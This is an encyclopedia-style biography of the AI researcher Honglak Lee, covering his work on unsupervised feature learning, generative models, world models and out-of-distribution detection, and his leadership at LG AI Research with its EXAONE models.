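# Honglak Lee: career, research and public views, from Stanford to Michigan, Google Brain and LG AI Research

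## Stanford to 2010: learning features from unlabelled data

Honglak Lee (이홍락) is a machine-learning researcher. Much of his work is on representation learning, in which a model learns useful descriptions of raw data, such as edges and object parts in images, instead of having people design them. His University of Michigan home page lists him as a professor of computer science and engineering there and as executive vice president and chief scientist of LG AI Research, the South Korean LG group's AI laboratory. He is also the laboratory's co-head, the title 강 (2026) gave him in a press photograph caption in *대담 나누는 이홍락·조지 카메론*.

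Lee graduated from Seoul National University in 2003 with a double major in physics and computer science. At Stanford, he earned master's degrees in applied physics and computer science in 2006 and a PhD in computer science in 2010. His adviser was Andrew Ng, who led a machine-learning group there.

### Hand-made features and scarce labels

In the 2000s, a program that recognised pictures or speech usually had two parts. The first, designed by people, turned pixels or sound waves into "features", and the second, a learning algorithm, sorted the features into classes. Lee's doctoral thesis, *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Sparse Hierarchical Representations* (2010), used the example of a motorcycle to explain the problem with this approach. A photograph can have hundreds of thousands of pixels, and the brightness of any one of them is almost no help in deciding whether it shows a motorcycle.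 Knowing that it shows a wheel and a handlebar nearly settles the question, but specialists spent weeks, months or even years tuning such features by hand, and features made for one kind of data did not carry over to another.

Labels were also scarce. In supervised learning, a program learns from examples that people have marked with the right answer, and marking them takes a lot of labour. Unlabelled pictures were plentiful on the web. Lee planned to get the features through unsupervised learning, which uses data that no one has labelled, and to use the few available labels only in the last step.

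Neural networks could already learn features. A neural network is a stack of layers. Each unit computes a number from the weighted outputs of the layer below, and training adjusts the weights. Units near the input may come to respond to edges, and units higher up to combinations of edges. Given enough labelled examples, a network learns its features while learning the task. Lee discussed this work in the thesis but took a different approach, on the grounds that convolutional neural networks, the kind that had succeeded with images, did not work well with few training examples.

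### Sparse coding

Lee's first answer was sparse coding, a method that Bruno Olshausen and David Field had developed in the 1990s while studying the visual cortex. It rebuilds a small patch of an image as a weighted sum of templates, or "basis vectors", using few templates for any one patch. The templates themselves come from the data, and there can be more of them than the patch has pixels. Learning a large set took far too long, however, and Lee, Battle and colleagues, in *Efficient sparse coding algorithms*, set out to fix that. Lee wrote the paper, for the 2006 NIPS conference, with Alexis Battle, Rajat Raina and Ng. Up to a constant factor, the problem is to choose the templates B and the weights s that minimise

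Σ ‖x − Bs‖² + γ Σ |s|, with each template's squared length at most c.

Here x is a patch, written as a list of pixel values, and the first sum runs over all the patches. The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the real patch and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the absolute values of all the weights, and γ sets the strength of this penalty.

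Suppose a patch has two pixels with values (3, 4), γ is 1, and three templates of length 1 are available: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Weights of 3 and 4 on the first two templates rebuild the patch exactly, with a penalty of 7. A weight of 5 on the third also rebuilds it exactly, with a penalty of only 5. Reducing that weight to 4.5 adds an error of 0.25 but lowers the total to 4.75, which is the minimum. The penalty therefore leads to a solution with one template instead of two, and makes its weight slightly smaller than an exact rebuild requires.

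That was easy because the templates were given. In practice both B and s are unknown, and they multiply each other, which makes the problem harder. Suppose the patch is the single number 1, with one template b and one weight s. Setting both to 1 gives a perfect fit, and so does setting both to −1, yet halfway between these solutions both are zero and the reconstruction is blank. The problem is therefore not convex. It has more than one valley, and a method that only moves downhill may end in the wrong one. If either B or s is held fixed, however, finding the other is a convex problem, with a single valley whose bottom an algorithm can reliably reach. Lee and his co-authors therefore solve for the weights, then for the templates, and repeat until the total stops falling. No step can raise the total, but the final pair may not be the best possible.

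They invented "feature-sign search" to find the weights. The absolute value in the penalty has a kink at zero, so the simplest methods fail. If the sign of every weight were known, the kink would disappear and ordinary algebra would give the answer, so the algorithm guesses the signs, solves for the weights, and corrects the guesses. In the example, it starts with all weights at zero and picks the third template, whose weight reduces the error fastest. It guesses that this weight is positive and solves for it, getting 4.5. Then it checks the other two templates. Using either one would now reduce the error at a rate of 0.6 or 0.8 per unit of weight but add 1 per unit to the penalty, so the search ends. They proved that the algorithm always finds the optimal weights in a finite number of steps.

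The template step needs the cap on length because otherwise ever longer templates and ever smaller weights would shrink the penalty toward zero without making the code any sparser. With the weight fixed at 4.5, the best third template would be about (0.67, 0.89), which is longer than 1, so a cap of 1 shortens it to (0.6, 0.8). The paper solves this step through the Lagrange dual, an equivalent problem with one variable per template. For 1,000 templates of 1,000 pixels each, this reduces the unknowns from a million to 1,000.

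Used together, the two new algorithms converged in 260 seconds on 1,000 natural-image patches, compared with 2,768 seconds for the best pairing of older methods in the comparison. On speech, they took 248 seconds, compared with 8,671. They learned 1,024 templates for 14-by-14-pixel patches in about two hours, while the older method for learning templates had produced nothing reasonable after 24 hours. Lee and colleagues also released the MATLAB code.

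With Raina, Battle and Benjamin Packer, Lee used faster sparse coding to address the shortage of labels, an approach the group called self-taught learning. To tell cars from motorcycles with few labelled pictures, a system first learns templates from unlabelled pictures of any subject, then describes the labelled pictures in terms of those templates. Lee and colleagues reported that this cut test error by 11 to 36 percent on tasks with images, audio and text.

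### Convolutional deep belief networks

Sparse coding of images learns edges, which are much simpler than object parts such as wheels. Learning those parts takes more layers, and in 2006 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues showed how to train a stack of layers without labels, in a model they named the deep belief network. Lee, Chaitu Ekanadham and Ng added sparsity to it in a 2008 paper. But these networks could take in a few thousand numbers at most, and an image of 200 by 200 pixels has 40,000. Lee, Roger Grosse, Rajesh Ranganath and Ng scaled the model to images of that size in *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations* (2009).

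The building block is the restricted Boltzmann machine, which has one layer of visible units v (the pixels) and one layer of hidden units h (the features, each on or off). "Restricted" means that connections run only between the layers, never within one. The model gives every combination of pixels and features an energy,

E(v, h) = −Σ vᵢWᵢⱼhⱼ − Σ bⱼhⱼ − Σ cᵢvᵢ,

and a probability proportional to exp(−E), so low energy means high probability. (This is the version for black-and-white pixels; b and c are constants that make a unit more or less ready to switch on.) If a pixel and a feature tend to be on together, a large weight W between them lowers the energy of that combination. Because the model assigns probabilities to whole images, it is a generative model, one that can produce new data resembling its training data.

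Computing the exact gradient for training would take far too long, so the authors used a standard shortcut called contrastive divergence. It infers the features from a real image, rebuilds an image from those features, and infers the features again. It then shifts the weights to make the real image more probable and the rebuilt one less probable.

An ordinary machine of this kind has to learn a separate edge detector for every place an edge might appear. Lee and his co-authors made each detector a small filter and used the same weights at every position, as convolutional networks do. Their first layer had 24 filters of 10 by 10 pixels, or 2,400 weights. On a 200-by-200-pixel image, each filter fits in 36,481 positions. Using a separate unit for each filter at each position, and connecting every unit to every pixel, would take about 35 billion weights.

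Higher layers also need to cover more of the image than lower ones. Convolutional networks manage this with max-pooling, which splits a layer's output into small blocks and passes only the largest value in each up to the next layer. Lee wanted information to flow back down as well, and the paper's main invention, probabilistic max-pooling, allows it. In each block at most one feature unit may be on, and a pooling unit above the block is on exactly when one of them is. A block of 2 by 2 units then has five possible states instead of sixteen, because either one of the four units is on or all are off. The model draws one of the five at random, weighting each unit by the exponential of its input and "all off" by 1. If the four inputs are 2, 0, 0 and −1, the first unit is on with probability 0.69 and the whole block is off with probability 0.09. A higher layer influences the draw by adding its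 signal to the inputs. Inference in a three-layer network ran about 10 times slower without pooling and more than 100 times slower without shared weights.

The network is trained one layer at a time. Once a layer is trained, its weights are frozen and its output becomes the input for the next. Training also includes a term that keeps most units off most of the time. When the authors removed this term, the first layer no longer learned edges.

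### What the tests found

Lee and his co-authors first trained two layers on photographs of natural scenes. The first learned edges at various angles, and many units in the second responded to corners, contours and surface boundaries. They then used these features, unchanged, with an ordinary classifier on Caltech-101, a standard set of object photographs. Adding the second layer's features to the first's raised accuracy from 53.2 to 57.7 percent with 15 labelled images per category, and from 60.5 to 65.4 percent with 30. Raina's earlier features from sparse coding had reached 46.6 percent with 15 images.

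The best system in the comparison that used a single type of hand-designed feature scored 59.0 and 66.2 percent, so learned features roughly matched hand-designed ones but did not beat them. Systems that combined many hand-designed features did much better. In the journal version, *Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations with Convolutional Deep Belief Networks*, Lee, Grosse and colleagues (2011) cited one that scored 77.7 percent with 30 images per category. They expected their own features to help in such combinations too, but did not test this.

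On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the advantage depended on the number of labelled training examples. The table gives the percentage of digits each method got wrong, including the best competing method in the paper for each number of labels.

| Labelled digits | Convolutional deep belief network | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| 2,000 | 2.13 | 2.53 |
| 3,000 | 1.91 | 1.83 |
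| 5,000 | 1.59 | 1.52 |
| 60,000 | 0.82 | 0.64 |

The method ranked first when labels were fewest but fell behind when there were 3,000 or more. The margins are small, but this is the pattern one would expect if unlabelled data compensate for missing labels.

The most striking pictures showed features for object parts. The authors kept the edge layer and trained two more layers on up to 100 images from a single category, such as faces or cars. The second layer learned to represent parts of the object, and the third combined them into something close to the whole. The authors also measured how well individual features distinguished faces, motorbikes and cars, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For faces, the average score rose from 0.39 in the first layer to 0.86 in the second and 0.95 in the third. For cars, it rose from 0.43 to 0.72 to 0.87.

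The training images were not entirely unlabelled, since a person had already sorted the faces from the cars, but the network was given no information about where the object or its parts were. A second experiment partly addressed this concern by mixing cars, faces, motorbikes and airplanes together without labels. The third layer still grew more specific to single categories than the layers below it.

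They also blacked out the left half of face images. After a single upward pass, the second layer was almost inactive on the blacked-out side, but when the third layer could send signals back down, the second layer filled in part of the missing face. In the journal version, Lee and colleagues called this a proof of concept and acknowledged that specialised face-completion programs might do better.

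The 2009 paper won the best application paper award at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, and ICML's *For Participants* page also lists it as a best student paper winner. In the same year, Lee, Peter Pham, Yan Largman and Ng applied the method to sound in *Unsupervised feature learning for audio classification using convolutional deep belief networks*. The features it learned from unlabelled speech corresponded to phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. This result may support Lee's case more than a further gain on an image benchmark would, because hand-made image features could not have been applied to speech at all.

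### After 2012

The method did not last as a way to recognise images. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton trained a convolutional network, with no unsupervised stage, on about 1.2 million labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection and won that year's ImageNet competition by a wide margin. Lee had been right that networks trained this way did poorly with few examples, but large labelled collections and faster processors made it practical to train them on many, and supervised training soon became the dominant approach in computer vision. Researchers kept using shared filters and max-pooling, which Lee's model had borrowed from earlier convolutional networks, but largely stopped using restricted Boltzmann machines.

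Learning from unlabelled data returned in another form with language models. These train on raw text by predicting the next word, so the text supplies the right answers and nobody has to label it. Their training follows the order Lee had argued for in his thesis, learning general features from plentiful raw data first and then using a much smaller amount of labelled data for the task at hand.

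## Michigan and Google Brain, 2010 to 2020: generative models, prediction and reinforcement learning

Lee joined the University of Michigan faculty in 2010. The university's *Promotions for Regental Approval* (2016) includes his name without a rank. This was almost certainly his promotion to associate professor, since he was an assistant professor in 2013 and already had tenure by 2023. In May 2023 the Regents, who govern the university, approved him as a full professor, according to The University Record's *Regents approve faculty promotions*. His Michigan web page lists him as a professor in the header but still calls him an associate professor in the biography.

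For part of the decade he was also a research scientist at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group. His University of Michigan biography doesn't give the dates or terms of that job. His publication list includes papers with Google Brain staff every year from 2017, and when LG hired him in December 2020, it described the Google job as a past one (LG, 2020). He kept his Michigan professorship throughout, and Michigan students co-wrote several of the Google papers.

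At Stanford, Lee's models had learned features mainly to classify things. At Michigan and Google, he and his students increasingly built models that produce images, predict the future or choose actions.

### Images from captions

Reed, a doctoral student of Lee's, wanted to generate pictures from sentences, such as a description of a small bird with an orange beak. Earlier systems had used lists of attributes, which took specialist knowledge to draw up. In *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis*, Reed, Akata and colleagues (2016) used ordinary sentences instead. Many different pictures fit any one sentence, so a model trained to minimise average pixel error tends to blend them into a blur.

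A generative adversarial network, or GAN, avoids this by training two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an image, and the discriminator gives an image a score between 0 and 1 for how real it looks. The discriminator learns to score photographs high and generated images low, while the generator learns to produce images that score high. Any realistic bird can score well, so blending several birds into one image doesn't improve the score.

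Reed and his co-authors gave the caption to both networks. A third network, which they had already trained to match sentences with photographs, first converted the caption into a list of numbers. The generator received a compressed version of this list along with the random numbers, which let it produce many images from one caption.

A plain GAN of this kind has a weakness. In training, the discriminator sees real images with the right caption and generated images, so it gets no direct practice at spotting a realistic bird that does not fit its caption. The authors added a third kind of example, a real photograph with the wrong caption, which the discriminator must also score low. It learns to maximise

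log(s₁) + ½ [log(1 − s₂) + log(1 − s₃)],

where s₁ is the score for a real image with the right caption, s₂ for a real image with a wrong one, and s₃ for a generated image. Suppose the three scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The total is −0.96, and most of the shortfall comes from the mismatched caption. Lowering that score to 0.1 raises the total to −0.21, so the discriminator learns to check the caption as well as the realism, and the generator then has to satisfy both tests.

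They also averaged the numerical codes of two captions and trained the generator on the result. The averaged code has no corresponding photograph, but the discriminator can still score how well a generated image matches it. This fills gaps between the training captions without requiring new ones.

The tests used 11,788 photographs of 200 kinds of bird and 8,189 photographs of 102 kinds of flower, each with five captions. The researchers trained the model on 150 of the bird categories and tested it on the other 50. The generated images were only 64 by 64 pixels, and the researchers judged them mostly by eye. Many of the birds generated with the averaged captions were plausible and matched at least part of the description, while those generated without them often had some of the right colours but did not look real.

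Within a year, Han Zhang and colleagues' StackGAN raised the resolution of images generated from text to 256 by 256 pixels. *A Survey and Taxonomy of Adversarial Neural Networks for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2019) reviewed the fast-growing research on using GANs for this task. By 2022, diffusion models, which turn noise into an image in many small steps, had largely replaced GANs for text-to-image synthesis.

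### Predicting Atari games

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. A world model, a learned model that predicts how the environment will change in response to an action, could save it many trials. Earlier work on video prediction had mostly dealt with simple scenes such as bouncing balls, where the past frames nearly determine the next one. *Action-Conditional Video Prediction using Deep Networks in Atari Games* (Oh, Guo and colleagues, 2015) addressed prediction in video games, where the next frame also depends on the player's move.

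Their network compresses the last four frames into a list of 2,048 features, h, combines it with the action, a, and expands the result into a full colour frame of 210 by 160 pixels. The middle step is

h′ = W₃(W₁h ⊙ W₂a) + b,

where each W is a matrix of learned weights, b is a constant and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. If the network simply added the action to the features, "left" would shift them by the same amount whatever was on the screen. Multiplying makes the effect of the action depend on the scene. A separate full matrix for each of 18 possible actions would do this too, but would take about 75 million weights. The version with three matrices takes about 8.4 million and allows similar actions to share them.

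A predictor of this kind uses its own output as input for the next step, so small errors grow. The researchers therefore trained it first to predict one frame ahead, then three, then five. For each game, they used about 500,000 training frames, recorded while a copy of DQN, DeepMind's game-playing program, played with 30 percent of its moves chosen at random.

The predictions stayed reasonable for 30 to 500 steps, depending on the game. A hundred steps is about seven seconds of play. In Freeway, where the player crosses a road, the network correctly predicted after more than 250 steps that the player's figure would leave the top of the screen and reappear at the bottom.

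The network's weak points came partly from its training target, the squared error over all pixels. A ten-pixel bullet fills 0.03 percent of the frame, so leaving it out barely raises the error, although the bullet may end the game. Small objects also make the error figures hard to interpret. In every game, Oh and colleagues' network had a lower error than a version that ignored the player's actions, but the gap was small except in Seaquest, because the object the player controls covers so few pixels. Randomness was another problem, because Seaquest adds new objects at random on the left or right, and the network drew believable objects that were often not the ones that appeared.

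The authors also built a version with a recurrent memory, which reads one frame at a time. It could predict movements in Space Invaders that happen only every nine steps, too long a gap for a network that sees four frames. But it was less precise about position. In one example it placed the player a pixel or two short of a crossroads, so when the real player turned upward, the predicted one was still in the corridor and kept moving right.

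Lee and his coauthors tested whether the predictions helped a program play, which is a more useful measure than pixel error. They had DQN explore by picking actions whose predicted frames least resembled the ones it had recently seen. This more than doubled its score in Q*bert but made little difference in Space Invaders. *A Deep Learning Approach for Joint Video Frame and Reward Prediction* (2016) extended the approach to predict rewards as well as frames, and in 2019 Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues trained Atari-playing programs inside a learned video model.

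### PlaNet: planning without drawing the future

*Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced PlaNet, the Deep Planning Network. PlaNet predicts a "latent" state much smaller than a full frame, because predicting all 33,600 pixels is a lot of work if the purpose is only to choose a move. Lee was one of the paper's seven authors, and it was presented at ICML in 2019.

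PlaNet's latent state has two parts. The first is a deterministic function of the previous state and action, which helps the model retain information over many steps. The model samples the second from a probability distribution, so it can represent several possible futures, which the Atari predictor could not do. During training, PlaNet learns to reconstruct each image from the latent state and to predict the reward. The training loss also penalizes differences between the state PlaNet predicts before an image arrives and the state it infers afterwards.

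To choose an action, PlaNet draws 1,000 random sequences of 12 actions and uses the model to predict the total reward of each. It keeps the best 100, draws 1,000 new sequences resembling those, and repeats this for ten rounds. It then carries out only the first action of the resulting plan, receives the next image and plans again. Each decision takes 120,000 predicted steps. This is feasible because, as *Models, Pixels, and Rewards* (2020) explains, planning needs only the latent states and rewards, not images.

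Hafner and his co-authors tested PlaNet on six simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged "cheetah" run, with camera images as the only input. They mainly compared it with D4PG, a strong method that learns which actions to take without predicting their results. On the cheetah task, PlaNet scored 662 out of a possible 1,000 after 1,000 episodes of practice, while D4PG scored 524 after 100,000. PlaNet nearly matched D4PG on a walking task, scoring 951 to D4PG's 968, but was well behind on a task of spinning an object with a finger, scoring 700 to D4PG's 985. PlaNet's large and consistent advantage was that it needed less practice.

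These scores depend on using a lot of computation for planning. For a comparison with slower world models, *Models, Pixels, and Rewards* cut the candidate sequences from 1,000 to 128 and the training sequences from 50 steps to 12, and its results differed from the original ones.

Hafner's next system, Dreamer, kept the latent model but no longer searched at every step. It trained a policy, a network that picks actions directly, on sequences that the model generated. Its third version, in 2023, learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations.

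### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A classifier trained only on cats and dogs will label a lorry as one or the other, possibly with high confidence. Out-of-distribution detection aims to recognise such inputs, which differ in kind from the training data. A related problem is the adversarial example, an input altered slightly, often invisibly, to make the classifier get it wrong.

The simplest detector relies on the classifier's own confidence, the highest of the "softmax" probabilities that it assigns to its classes. Kimin Lee, Kibok Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured something else: how far the input's features lie from those of the training examples. Honglak Lee and Jinwoo Shin were the other authors. Their method works on a network that someone has already trained. For each class c it computes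 the average feature list μ_c, and for all classes together it computes one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the features spread and how they vary together. If f(x) is the feature list of a new input x, its confidence score is

M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

The score is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. Mahalanobis distance measures distance relative to the spread of the data.

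Suppose there are two features, with cats averaging (0, 0) and dogs (6, 0). Within each class, the first feature has a variance of 4 and the second has a variance of 0.25. Input A has features (2, 0) and input B has (0, 2), so both are 2 units from the cat average by ordinary distance. But A's squared Mahalanobis distance from the cat average is 2²/4 = 1, which is normal for a cat, and B's is 2²/0.25 = 16, which is very unusual. Both inputs are farther from the dog average, so their scores are −1 and −16, and a cut-off of −9 would reject only B.

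Softmax confidence ranks these two in the wrong order. If the classes are equally common and follow the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution that the method assumes, the probability of "cat" is 82 percent for A and 99 percent for B. A's probability is lower because A is closer to the dogs. B is unusual only in the second feature, which has the same average for cats and dogs and so doesn't affect the choice between them.

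The full detector has two more steps. It alters the input very slightly to bring it closer to the nearest class, which tends to help familiar inputs more than unfamiliar ones. It also takes a weighted sum of scores from several layers of the network. In a test with a network trained on small photographs of objects and animals, where the unfamiliar inputs were pictures of house numbers, the detector was right 95.75 percent of the time. ODIN, the best earlier method in the comparison, reached 91.08 percent, and plain softmax confidence reached 85.06 percent. *E-ADDA* (2022) repeated these figures when it adopted the detector. Without the two additional steps, the distance at the last layer did worse than ODIN.

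Later work questioned why the method works and how widely it applies. Kimin Lee and his co-authors had also classified images by their nearest Gaussian, with results comparable to or better than softmax. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) takes this as support for the Gaussian assumption. But *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) considers it implausible that all classes share one covariance, and attributes the detector's strength to information that is useless for classification, like the second feature in the example.

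House numbers are also an easy case because they look nothing like animals. In 2021 Jie Ren and colleagues showed that the distance often fails when the unfamiliar inputs resemble the training data, as when a network trained on one set of everyday objects is given other everyday objects. To address this, they subtracted the input's distance to the training data as a whole, so that only what is specific to the nearest class counts. Others dropped the Gaussian assumption and measured the distance to the nearest training examples.

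The claim about adversarial attacks is weaker. The paper tested the detector against four standard attacks, none of which took it into account. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had shown in 2017 that ten earlier detectors failed when attackers designed inputs to fool both the classifier and the detector, so good results on standard attacks are weak evidence that a detector would withstand such attackers.

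### Students and collaborators

Many of Lee's doctoral students went on to industry labs. Reed and Junhyuk Oh joined DeepMind. There, Reed was first author of Gato (2022), a single network that plays Atari games, captions images and controls a robot arm, and Oh worked on AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II. At Google, Kihyuk Sohn was first author of FixMatch (2020), a method for learning from few labels, and Ruben Villegas was first author of Phenaki (2022), which makes videos from text. Xinchen Yan worked on self-driving cars at Waymo. Kibok Lee became a professor at Yonsei University in Seoul. Lajanugen Logeswaran and Sungryull Sohn were at LG AI Research's American branch by 2022.

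Lee worked on reinforcement learning most often with the Michigan professors Satinder Singh and Richard Lewis. His University of Michigan publication list has ten papers with Singh between 2014 and 2021. The three also held a National Science Foundation (NSF) grant from 2015 to 2018. In the grant text, reproduced on Neurotree, they proposed Atari games as a test bed for three difficulties: complex images, rewards that arrive long after the action that earned them, and the need to remember things no longer on the screen. Lee's main partner outside Michigan for work on detecting unfamiliar inputs was Shin, of the Korean university KAIST.

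### Honours and the "top ten" description

Google gave Lee a Faculty Research Award in 2011, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation made him a research fellow in 2016. Michigan gave him the Morris Wellman Faculty Development professorship while he was an assistant professor. One of his papers, on object detection, won a public vote at the 2015 CVPR computer-vision conference. Another, written with Simon Kornblith, Mohammad Norouzi and Geoffrey Hinton, won a best-paper award at a 2019 workshop for a method of comparing what different neural networks have learned.

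In 2015 he received a CAREER award, the NSF's grant for early-career faculty, for a five-year project called "New Directions in Deep Representation Learning from Complex Multimodal Data". The first of its three parts was to separate the factors behind an image, such as the identity, viewpoint and emotion of a face. The second was to predict complex outputs, including in problems where one input has many right answers, and the third was to learn jointly from different kinds of data, such as images and text. Reed's work on captions falls under the last two.

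Lee's most often cited honour dates from 2013. LG and the Korean press regularly call him one of the world's top ten AI researchers or scholars. When LG announced his hiring in 2020, it said that IEEE, the engineers' professional association, had chosen him as one of the world's ten leading AI researchers in 2013. This refers to *AI's 10 to Watch* (Zeng, 2013), a list in the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems* that honoured ten "young stars" who had all completed their doctorates in the previous five years. Senior researchers made the nominations, a committee voted on a short list, and the magazine's boards made the final decision.

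The selection was therefore a serious one, but it compared Lee only with other recent graduates, which excluded Hinton, Ng and everyone else with an older doctorate. LG's 2020 announcement did not mention this restriction, and later versions did not mention the list either. LG (2022) called him a "world top-ten AI scholar", using a Korean word for an eminent authority, and The Asia Business Daily's *LG AI Research Appoints Lee Honglak and Lim Woohyung as New Co-Heads* repeated the description in 2025 without giving a year or an awarding body.

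## LG AI Research since December 2020: chief scientist and co-head

LG is a South Korean group whose companies make products including appliances, displays, chemicals, batteries and cosmetics. On 7 December 2020 it founded LG AI Research to serve all of these companies as part of a "digital transformation" strategy. The laboratory belongs to the group's management institute, and 16 affiliates took part, including LG Electronics and LG Chem. LG planned to spend about 200 billion won on it over three years, a little over $180 million at the time (LG, 2020).

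LG set up the laboratory to develop general AI technology, such as language and image processing, and to solve specific problems for its affiliates, such as predicting battery life or finding candidate drugs. To attract specialists, LG gave the laboratory a separate pay system and let researchers choose their projects instead of joining a fixed team. LG wanted about 100 core researchers there in 2021 and 1,000 trained AI experts across the group by 2023.

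LG hired Lee as Chief Scientist of AI, a new post. His duties were to secure core AI technology and set the medium- and long-term technology strategy. Bae Kyung-hoon, who had run the AI division at LG Sciencepark, became head of the laboratory and shared responsibility for strategy with Lee.

### The Ann Arbor center

In March 2022 LG AI Research opened its first research base outside Korea, a center led by Lee in Ann Arbor, home of the University of Michigan. LG had already signed a memorandum with the university's engineering college in February and a master research agreement in March, covering joint projects and access to potential recruits. The day after the opening, LG held a recruiting session for Michigan graduate students. The center planned to work on reinforcement learning, 3D scene understanding, reasoning with large language models, and bias and fairness. Moontae Lee, a University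 of Illinois professor who ran LG's Fundamental Research Lab, also led research there.

This arrangement put Honglak Lee on both sides of the partnership, as a Michigan professor and an LG executive. LG AI Research also funds some of his work with Michigan colleagues, including both papers described below, which disclose the funding.

### Co-head and dean

Bae left in 2025 to become South Korea's minister of science and ICT. On 21 July LG replaced him with two co-heads, Lee and Woohyung Lim, who had led the laboratory's Data Intelligence Lab. According to The Asia Business Daily, Lee continues to run the American research organisation, brings advanced AI technology into the laboratory and looks for talent worldwide. Lim oversees operations in Korea and the expansion of services based on EXAONE, the laboratory's family of AI models.

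Lee also became the first dean of LG's AI graduate school, the first in-house graduate school in Korea to win official approval. It was due to open on 30 September 2025. He told The Asia Business Daily that it would train AI experts who specialise in industrial fields. Lee also helps LG recruit. When the ICML conference met in Korea in July 2026, he and Lim spoke at an LG event for more than 100 master's and doctoral students.

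### Expert AI and Interactive AI

Lee describes the laboratory's ultimate goal as "Expert AI". In LG AI Research's *AI Scientist & AI Victor*, a conversation with the Go champion Lee Sedol, he defined this as AI that makes experts much more productive, helps them reach new results, and gives non-experts specialised help. He gave the example of a good lithium price forecast, which would help LG Energy Solution, the group's battery maker, decide when to buy lithium and how to schedule production.

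As co-head, he added a second term, "Interactive AI", for systems that act as well as answer questions. In LG AI Research's *Opening the Next Chapter with New Leadership*, he divided these into agentic AI, which plans and carries out tasks on computers, and physical AI, which works through robots, sensors and production equipment. He named three technologies that Interactive AI needs:

- World models for particular fields. A factory's model might use images and sensor readings, while one for business decisions might combine text with figures recorded over time.
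- Autonomous decision-making, in which the AI breaks a goal into smaller tasks, chooses tools and acts.
- Platforms that fit the AI to a customer's data and procedures. LG's include ChatEXAONE, an assistant for office work, and a "data foundry" that generates training data for specialised fields.

The first two clearly build on Lee's earlier work on PlaNet, but he now uses "world model" more loosely. PlaNet predicted the results of each action it might take, whereas a model that forecasts the lithium price need not include any actions. The third technology concerns products and customers, and has little precedent in his academic papers.

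The laboratory's favourite industrial example is Rhamsydil, an ingredient intended to prevent hair loss. LG Household & Health Care, the group's cosmetics company, worked with the laboratory to search for it among 420,000 candidate compounds. By the company's figures, the AI screened them in one day. Nam (2026), in *LG AI Research seeks to address industrial challenges with 'expert' AI models*, reported that the discovery process typically takes 22 months. LG AI Research's *LG Showcases EXAONE's Real-World Industry Impact and Latest AI Research* (2026) described the ingredient in July 2026 as still in preparation for sale. Because the 22 months is a typical duration and not the result of a side-by-side test, the comparison is stronger evidence of faster screening than of faster product development.

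### EXAONE and the national project

LG AI Research released EXAONE 1.0 in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT. The lab had reached version 3.5 by December 2024 and released 4.0 in July 2025. Artificial Analysis, which tests models from many developers, then ranked EXAONE 4.0 eleventh in the world, according to The Asia Business Daily's *LG AI Model 'Exaone 4.0' Ranks 11th Globally, 4th Among Open Models*. The model came first among Korean models and fourth among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

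In August 2025 the government chose LG's team as one of five for the Independent AI Foundation Model Project, its competition to develop domestic large models. The science ministry, where Bae had just become minister, runs the project. Public support includes computing and data. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the rival company Upstage, acknowledges help from a "GPU track" and a "data track". LG's partners include the chip designer FuriosaAI and the data company Superb AI.

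LG's models for the project are called K-EXAONE. According to the *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026), the first has 236 billion parameters (the network's adjustable weights) but uses only 23 billion at a time. It handles six languages and can take in about 256,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). K-EXAONE 2.0, released on 31 July 2026, has 750 billion parameters and uses 37 billion at a time.

Both models leave most of their parameters unused for any given token because they have a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which a layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. LG AI Research's *K EXAONE 2.0 750B A37B*, the model's description page, lists 256 experts, of which eight are active for each token, plus one that all tokens share. With this design, the second model is more than three times the size of the first but uses only about 1.6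 times as many parameters per token. This reduces computation but not memory, which still has to hold all 750 billion parameters.

K-EXAONE 2.0 also reduces the computation needed for long documents. Language models use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier tokens, and in the simplest design every layer can use the whole preceding text. Most of K-EXAONE 2.0 consists of repeating groups of four layers, in which three use only a 128-token window and the fourth uses the full text. At the maximum length of 262,144 tokens, the full window is 2,048 times as long as the short one.

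The design of LG's model resembles that of rival SK Telecom's *A.X K2*, which has 688 billion parameters, uses 33 billion at a time and also activates eight of 256 experts. Any large difference in ability between the two probably comes from their training.

The best independent evidence of K-EXAONE's standing is the first model's score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. The Korea Times (2026) reported that it scored 32 in January 2026, ranking first in Korea and seventh in the world among open-weight models. It was the only model in the top ten from outside China and the United States. Artificial Analysis's *K-EXAONE* page later gave the same model an estimated 14. Released weights do not get worse with time, so the lower number must reflect a change in the index or in how Artificial Analysis estimated the score.

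In LG's own tests, the average score over 24 benchmarks rose modestly, from 63.3 for the first model to 70.1 for the second, as 권 and 서 (2026) reported in *LG AI연구원, 국내 최대 750B 'K-엑사원 2.0' 공개*. The newer model passed the project's second evaluation in August. Lim acknowledged that the improvement might look gradual but argued that LG had to learn to train at this scale before it could compete with the largest foreign models, according to 박 (2026) in *'K-엑사원' 독파모 3차수 진출…LG "글로벌 프런티어 AI 도전"*. In September Kim Yoo-chul, the laboratory's head of strategy, said that some gap with the global technology companies' models remained, as 김 (2026) reported in *LG AI연구원 "엑사원 외부 공급 계획…프런티어 모델 도전 병행"*.

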